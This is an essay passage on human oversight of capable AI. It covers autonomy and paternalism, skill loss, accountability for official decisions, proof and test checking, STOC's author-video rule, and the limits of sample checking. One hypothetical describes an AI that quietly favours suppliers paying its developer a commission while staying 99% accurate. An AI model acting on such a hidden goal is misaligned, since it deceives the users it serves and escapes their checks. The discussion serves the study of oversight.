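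The two sides are closer than the quotations suggest. Their companies all sell AI that does more and more work on its own, and their leaders all reject rule by AI. But Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is hard to apply. For example, software that processes housing benefit claims from start to finish completes a task but also determines who can pay their rent.

### The user's own aims and choices

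People may have reasons to stay involved even when they are less accurate than the AI. One is that they know what they want. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. An AI that compares fares perfectly may be unable to tell whether the shop owner would mind leaving at 6 a.m.

An AI with years of someone's messages and purchases might predict their preferences better than they can. Even if Mill is right that people know their own interests best, they can state their aims without checking how the AI meets them. His argument supports asking clarifying questions and letting users edit plans, but not making them recalculate an invoice.

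Mill also thought that a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, whether or not it is the best in itself. The columnist Ezra Klein made a related case in October 2026. He imagined a button that would bring wealth and new cures but require people to give up control, and argued that people want recognition and struggle as well as prosperity. Fondacaro (2026) summarizes this argument in *Would I Press the AI Button?* and replies that it is the view from the top, since most people already depend on things that only others understand. They do, but someone who depends on engineers to build a bridge still decides where to go.

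A more serious objection is that imposing friction on a willing adult is paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. Someone who has thought it over and decided to let the AI choose has made their own choice, and a compulsory wait overrides it, even though the wait is meant to protect their agency.

In Mill's example, a bystander may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall in the river. If the man knows the risk and wants to cross anyway, the bystander may only warn him. This suggests that designers may add warnings, or pauses that the user can switch off, but that a compulsory pause needs another justification, such as a risk to other people or the user's own earlier request for it. Mill exempted children from his argument, so it doesn't rule out compulsory coaching in schools.

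### Skills for when the AI fails

People who rarely practice a task may be unable to do it when the AI is unavailable. Šucha (2026), in *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, argues that AI harms people by helping them, because they don't practice the tasks it does well. Institutions get no warning of this because they measure output, which AI keeps high. Šucha proposes an index of what staff can still do without the system. The drop in detection during colonoscopies without AI may be an example of lost skill, though other causes could explain it.

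But preserving a user's skill as a backup can lower overall accuracy. Suppose that without practice, a user working alone would go from solving 70 of 100 problems to solving 62, and that forced reflection would prevent the decline. With a 99% accurate AI, forced reflection lowers accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI is available and raises it by eight when it isn't, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is unavailable for more than 37% of cases. The skill may also be of little use when the AI is running but wrong. In Anthropic's coding study, the human testers stopped only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the automated check had missed.

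These numbers are a reason not to force users to reflect on every case, but the owner could still practice by working out one invoice in 50 alone and then using the AI's answer regardless. This would take time but wouldn't reduce accuracy. A hospital that could lose its software in a cyberattack has a stronger reason to practice than a shop that could wait a day for its software to come back.

### Someone to answer for the decision

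The law professor Thomas A. Smith accepts that following advice is often rational when it is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgment, according to the abstract of his essay in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). People deciding their own affairs can judge how much their participation matters, but when an official decides for others, those people have a claim to a decision by someone who must answer for it. A judge who uses a machine's analysis must therefore make it their own rather than merely sign it. In the housing benefit example, the caseworker would have to be able to explain why €2,400 in back pay counts as monthly income, and would probably find that it doesn't.

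Claimants also have an interest in getting the right result. If forced reflection lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, it would cause 476 extra wrong decisions in 10,000 claims. An official who can't improve on the AI might also be blamed for mistakes they had no real chance of catching. An office can instead answer for its decisions by giving reasons, reversing mistakes on appeal and compensating people. Smith's argument therefore supports contestability more strongly than it supports making an official reflect on every case.

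Smith also identifies two problems that appeals may not solve. First, institutions often require reasons only from people who depart from a recommendation, which encourages people to defer. Fogliato and colleagues' proposal that radiologists explain their disagreements with a confident AI would have this effect. A hospital could offset it by also asking for reasons for a random sample of agreements. Second, software that prepares a case can determine which questions the official considers. If it omits the possibility of back pay, the caseworker may review the file carefully and still miss it.

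### Flawed goals behind accurate answers

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine with a badly specified goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Accuracy scores can miss such a flaw. Suppose three suppliers offer the same lamps at the same price, and an AI always picks the one that pays its developer a commission. The owner could defend each choice, and the AI's accuracy would still be 99%.

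An agent can strongly influence judgment calls. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the agent was randomly assigned to favor. If a decision had two equally attractive options, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it only about half the time. Judgment calls often have more than one reasonable answer, so the result doesn't mean that the analysts chose badly, and overreliance and underreliance can't measure the agent's influence.

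Forced reflection probably would not expose a hidden goal. An owner who thinks hard about one choice of supplier will find nothing wrong with it, because the bias shows only across many choices. Developers and outside evaluators are better placed to look for that pattern. A stop button or a spending limit can still help users by restricting the damage, even if nobody has discovered the flaw.

### Goals, proofs and tests

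If people can't usefully check every answer, they could set the goals and leave the rest to the AI. People know their own goals best, and participants in the Magentic-UI study edited plans mostly to add their preferences. But people often discover what they want while doing the work. An owner who asks for the cheapest lamps may see the options and realize that being able to repair them matters more.

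The agent can also influence the goals. Anthropic's analysts were supposed to make the decisions that this proposal reserves for people, such as what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. It might help to ask users to record their preference before the agent suggests one. This wouldn't lower accuracy where several answers are equally reasonable.

Another proposal is to check a proof or a test instead of the work itself. Software can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, however the AI found it. A person then has to check only that the theorem and its definitions mean what they should. Tests of a computer program give weaker assurance because they cover only the situations someone thought of. A program that calculates sales tax might pass 200 tests and still get refunds wrong because none of the tests included one. If the same AI wrote the program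 and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. Many decisions, such as which job to take, have no comparable proof or test.

### Authors who must explain their proofs

A proof can be correct even if none of its authors understands it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 to address this problem. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why it matters. Authors may use AI, but every submission needs a video in which at least one author explains the work.

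STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20- to 30-minute video with the author visible. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers mainly judge the paper, which must contain all the proofs, and they don't have to watch the video. However, they may reject even a technically strong paper for a poor talk.

The conference could therefore reject a correct and important result because its authors can't explain it. This makes sense because the conference exists for researchers to meet as well as to collect true theorems, and the organizers see little use in talks by people who can't answer basic questions about their own papers. The rule protects human understanding for its own sake and for the next researcher who needs it, without requiring people to be better than AI at finding proofs.

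The video is an imperfect test of understanding. Nobody can interrupt it with a question, so an author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI. Watching one 25-minute video for each of the 1,665 submissions STOC lists would also take the 99 committee members about seven hours each, if they split the videos evenly. STOC had about half as many submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee will not announce its decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to know how well the rules work.

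### Checking a sample

People could also check only some of an AI's decisions. Suppose the shop's software processes 1,000 invoices a month and gets 1% wrong, and the owner checks 50 at random. The owner has a 39% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>), and most of the month's ten mistakes will go through. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 10%, that chance would be over 99%. Sampling is therefore a good way to notice that a system has become much worse, but it doesn't stop most individual mistakes.

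Random checks are especially poor at finding rare disasters. To have a 95% chance of catching a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 payments, the owner would have to check about 30,000. A better plan is to check every large or irreversible payment and a random sample of the rest.

The person checking also needs better information or more time than an ordinary user has. Suppose a checker is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the AI is right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 6% of cases, and the checker will be wrong in five out of six of those.
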